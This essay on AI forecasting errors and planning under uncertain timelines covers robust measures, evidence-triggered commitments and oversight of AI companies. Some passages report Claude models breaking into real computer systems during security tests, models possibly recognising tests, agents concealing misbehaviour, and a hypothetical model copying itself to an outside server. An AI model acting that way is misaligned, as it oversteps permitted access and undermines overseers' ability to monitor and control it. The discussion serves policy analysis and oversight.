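Forecasters have often underestimated AI. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of how well AI would do on MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions. The forecasters expected the best score to reach about 13% by the middle of 2022, but it reached 50%. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, experts gave AI about a 9% chance of a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters gave it about 2%. AI systems achieved this in July 2025.

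Over five years, the average Metaculus forecast of the time left until AGI fell from about 50 years to about five. A government that had planned around the 50-year figure would have lost most of its preparation time without any dramatic announcement.

Some prominent sceptics have also revised their views. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan concede that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in areas such as cybersecurity and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025), Kapoor and the *AI 2027* forecasters expected that by 2028 AI would score too high on existing benchmarks for them to be informative. By August 2026 this had already happened to Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research, according to *Anthropic's August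 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentator's reading of the company's report. Those are one company's tests, and the 2025 essay's prediction that AI will keep failing at some routine tasks until at least 2029 may still prove right.

These examples do not show that AI always beats forecasts. Median forecast dates for AGI moved later during 2025, and people remember surprises better than roughly correct predictions. But planning only for disappointment is no more cautious than planning only for a breakthrough.

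Companies can also miss warnings in their own records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The models had been led to believe they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases. It didn't find the fourth, which happened in January, until August, when it was gathering transcripts to share with METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The wider search suggests that such cases were rare, but the delay in finding the fourth suggests that the company may be slow to notice one.

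In METR's October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models from July posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. Their best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples omitted from the public version made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

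The review was fairly light, since Jurkovic and colleagues relied on the internal version of Anthropic's report and did not have the deeper access that METR staff later received. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing. The review does not show that the models were misaligned, and Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk was low, which a reader could cite as evidence of a false alarm. But if models are safe mainly because they are not yet very capable, each improvement weakens that reason for confidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models grow. It also acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, in which case good behaviour in a test would reveal less about behaviour elsewhere.

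A missed warning does more harm when institutions are slow. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, but the Act didn't enter into force until August 2024, and many of its duties started later. ChatGPT appeared while the Act was being negotiated, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI preparedness* recommends that European countries prepare their tax systems for a fall in income from work, and lists this among the reforms that take longest. If such a reform takes eight years, and convincing evidence appears three years before many people lose their jobs, a government that waits for the evidence will finish the reform five years late.

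*America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) argues that governments often see the forces behind a crisis and still fail to plan for it. It cites the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Each overturned an American president's foreign policy and forced officials to improvise. These examples are easy to choose in hindsight, and governments also foresaw many crises that never came. Still, the examples show that a government can suffer badly for neglecting a possibility it had not ruled out.

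### Planning without a date

Since nobody can know how AI will develop, Chorev and Predd want officials to prepare for events that could force a decision this decade, whether they are optimistic or pessimistic about the technology. This is more modest than their article's title, which seems to call for governments to treat the worst case as a fact. Planning for a crisis costs little compared with carrying out the plan, so by the decision rule it can be worth doing even if the crisis is unlikely. They also want Washington to look for ways to make the United States more competitive. Those steps need separate justification, because a rival may respond to them by racing harder.

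Narayanan and Kapoor put more weight on resilience, the capacity to limit harm when something unexpected happens. They are wary of precautions aimed at a single scenario because defences against one danger can increase another. Keeping powerful AI in a few hands might help contain a superintelligence, but it concentrates wealth and power. Releasing models openly spreads power more widely, but would make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend cautiously promoting competition and open models for now, while being ready to change course. That readiness matters because nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it.

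Kapoor and Narayanan's later concessions about cybersecurity count against their forecasts more than against their strategy of resilience, which is most useful when forecasts may be wrong. They also maintain that recent incidents support one of their main claims. In those incidents, AI agents misbehaved publicly and hid it badly while they were still far from able to cause serious harm. If that pattern continues, societies will get usable warnings. The incidents are much less reassuring if agents become better at concealment before they become dangerous.

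Because experts disagree about when transformative AI will arrive, Ord thinks everyone should spread their expectations over a wide range of dates, an approach he calls broad timelines. His own 80% range is three to 100 years. He compares a minister who picks whichever credible date is most convenient to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Ord wants governments and universities to do more to prepare for an early arrival. But he suspects that people already working on AI risk are neglecting projects that take five years or more to produce results, such as founding a research field.

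His example is a book that takes about five years to have an effect. In early 2026 he put the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book kept 80% of its value. Several forecasts have moved earlier since then. At a 50% chance, the book would keep half its value and would still be the best choice for a writer whose next-best project was less than half as good.

The research group Forethought asks a slightly different question, namely in which of the possible futures an extra year of work would do the most good. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares futures in which AI research becomes fully automated by 2027, 2035 or 2045. Many people favour the earliest because it is the most neglected and probably the most dangerous. But preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future that follows would be a good one, so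 the value of the work is

reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover

Two of Forethought's researchers each estimated the second term, mainly from the chances of avoiding extreme concentrations of power, other catastrophes and bad values. One put it at 0.21 for 2027 and 0.27 for 2035, and the other at 0.044 and 0.068. Their estimates of how good the future would be differ by a factor of four or five, but both are higher for 2035 than for 2027, by about 30% and 50% respectively. On these figures, cutting takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case is worth as much as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case. Both researchers rated 2045 lowest, largely because they expect China to have more influence by then.

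Forethought concludes that experienced researchers who can start at once should probably concentrate on early arrival, and that funders should lean towards dates nearer 2035, because a new field cannot absorb billions of dollars in a year or two. The researchers say they might have ranked the dates differently on another day. They also leave out how likely each date is, which could easily determine which one to focus on. If 2027 were twice as likely as 2035, that would outweigh a 50% difference in the value of the future. The AI Futures Project's November forecasts would therefore favour early-arrival work, other things being equal, while the expert panel's much later median would not.

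One reply to Ord is that most people should focus on early arrival anyway, because such work remains useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at a late arrival is often useless if AI comes early. Suppose work aimed at an early date is worth 10 if AI comes early and 6 if it comes late, and work aimed at a late date is worth 10 if AI comes late and 2 if it comes early. If q is the chance of early arrival, the first kind is better when

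10q + 6(1 − q) > 2q + 10(1 − q)

which holds when q is above one third. If neither kind of work were any use at the wrong date, q would have to be above one half. So the reply can justify a focus on early arrival even for someone who thinks late arrival is more likely.

Forethought accepts part of this, since a research community that forms around an urgent problem can move on to others. But slow research may transfer better than the reply assumes. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that even an unfinished research programme could help if AI systems that can do research arrive early, because people could direct them to continue it. In the example, the threshold would return to one half if slow work were worth 6 rather than 2 when AI arrives early.

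The reply also covers only research, not everything people do because they expect AI soon. A method for monitoring AI agents will probably still be useful in 2040. But a company that builds more powerful models to lead on safety may instead speed up the race, which would leave the world with less time if the early date was wrong.

### Measures that pay in every case

A *robust measure* is worth its cost whether transformative AI comes early, late or never. The security standard in the worked example does not quite qualify, because it costs 1 and has no benefit if the event never comes. It is good insurance, but someone who put p below 5% could reasonably refuse to pay for it. If the standard also prevented losses of 1.5 from ordinary theft, it would be robust, and the decision would no longer depend on timelines.

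Narayanan and Kapoor list several policies that they think would help however AI develops, including protecting whistleblowers, requiring companies to report serious incidents, building early-warning systems and hiring more technical experts into government. Such policies appeal to people with very different expectations about AI. In 2024 a group of scientists from China and Western countries urged states to agree on preparations for advanced AI "regardless of their development timescale", according to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. RAND's AGI Rideout strategy is based on a similar idea.

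Even robust measures take up people and time that could be used elsewhere. An expert whom the government hires at close to industry pay is not available to a hospital or a start-up, and incident reports are useful only if someone reads them. Some preparedness proposals are bets on continued AI progress. The Centre for Future Generations recommends both hiring experts and creating special zones in which Europe can expand its computing infrastructure. If AI progress stalled, the experts would still be useful, but the computing centres could stand idle.

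The more serious objection is that robust measures may be too weak. A package that averts 20% of a loss of 100 still leaves a loss of 80. A person who expects transformative AI within two years will not be satisfied with whistleblower protection, and may be right to want more. Robust measures should be adopted first because they can begin before people agree on when transformative AI will arrive, but that is no reason to reject a more burdensome measure that passes the test on its own.

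### Commitments triggered by evidence

A government or company can also decide in advance how it will respond if certain evidence appears. For example, it might promise to stop training larger models if an AI system copies itself to an outside server during a test. Such a commitment keeps much of the benefit of waiting for more evidence, and the government or company doesn't have to devise a response during a crisis.

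A commitment to slow down only if a trigger is met can also suit people who disagree about how likely that is. Suppose the slowdown would cause a loss of 20 units. A sceptic who sees a 5% chance of the trigger being met expects the commitment to cause a loss of 1 unit, while someone who sees a 60% chance expects a loss of 12 units but also expects it to prevent something much worse. Both can sign without first having to persuade the other.

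It is hard to agree on whether the evidence has appeared. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe by automating research. But even with extensive access to private data, METR's evaluators could not be certain whether those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, and they thought it plausible that they had.

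Outsiders have less evidence to work with. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because it said the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its overall conclusions. It added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing everything would not have settled the disagreement. A trigger works best when it is tied to one observable event, but the most important changes, such as a general acceleration of research, may not be marked by any one event.

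A company that sets its own threshold for action can also change it. Anthropic's August report includes a changed threshold for automated AI research. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays the criticism that the latest version of Anthropic's safety policy dropped earlier promises to slow down or stop unilaterally if the company could not show that the risk was acceptable. Dario Amodei defended the changes as necessary for flexibility. That defense has some merit, since a threshold written in 2024 may measure the wrong thing in 2026. But if a company can rewrite a commitment when it becomes burdensome, competitors have little reason to hold back in return.

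Outside inspectors might make such promises easier to trust. In September, Amodei called for every leading AI company to give independent auditors nearly the same access as employees, and he said Anthropic would start alone. Six METR staff members received such access from 15 October, and Anthropic has no right to veto the risk analysis they publish, according to 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

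*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR's oversight falls far short of that of the bank supervisors to whom Amodei compared it. It objects that METR has too few staff, that some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can withdraw their access at any time. METR has disclosed those ties, and its October review was critical even though Anthropic could have blocked it. METR's lack of legal authority is harder to answer, because an inspector who reports that a trigger has been met cannot make the company act, whereas a law could.

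The trigger for building a safeguard also has to leave enough time to build it. Suppose AI becomes dangerous when it can complete projects that take a person a month, or about 20 working days. If the length of project it can complete doubles every four months, and the safeguard takes a year to build, the trigger has to be set at projects of two and a half days. Such an early trigger will produce more false alarms, so the first response should be easy to carry out and reverse, and more burdensome steps should wait for stronger evidence.

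### Eight actions compared

The outcomes of the actions below differ more when the forecast is wrong than when it is right. "Late" means that transformative AI arrives decades after the people who acted expected it.

| Action | If transformative AI comes early | If it comes late | If it never comes | Can people undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Require AI companies to meet a security standard | Thieves and hostile states find dangerous models harder to steal | Protection continues, though the standard needs updating | Companies bear a modest cost and suffer fewer ordinary thefts | Yes, apart from the money already spent |
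| Bomb a rival's data centres | The rival may lose some time; people die and a wider war may follow | The same deaths, for a delay that probably no longer matters | The same deaths, for nothing | No |
| Skip safety tests to release a model sooner | The company may gain a short lead, with a higher risk of disaster | Users live with faults that testing might have caught | The same faults, with no lasting lead | Partly; a company can withdraw a model but not the harm it has done |
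| Borrow heavily to build data centres | Customers get computing power they need, though competition may take the profits | Most chips are obsolete before demand arrives | Investors and lenders lose money; some buildings and grid connections find other uses | Partly; owners can resell buildings more easily than old chips |
| Stop paying into a pension | No loss if everyone is rich or dead; a serious loss if income goes mainly to owners of capital | A smaller pension | A smaller pension | Mostly, if the saver starts again within a few years |
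| Stop training new medical specialists | Students avoid years of preparation for work that disappears | Patients face a shortage for years | The shortage lasts until new specialists qualify | Only as fast as people can train |
| Move grants from malaria nets to AI safety | The research may help to prevent a catastrophe; children die of malaria | Some of the research remains useful; the same children die | Ordinary AI may be somewhat safer; the same children die | Future grants, yes; the deaths, no |
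| Agree to slow AI development if specified evidence appears | Developers slow down in time, if the trigger works and they keep their word | Monitoring costs continue, and false alarms may cause some delays | The same costs, with no catastrophe to avert | Yes, though withdrawing makes later promises harder to believe |
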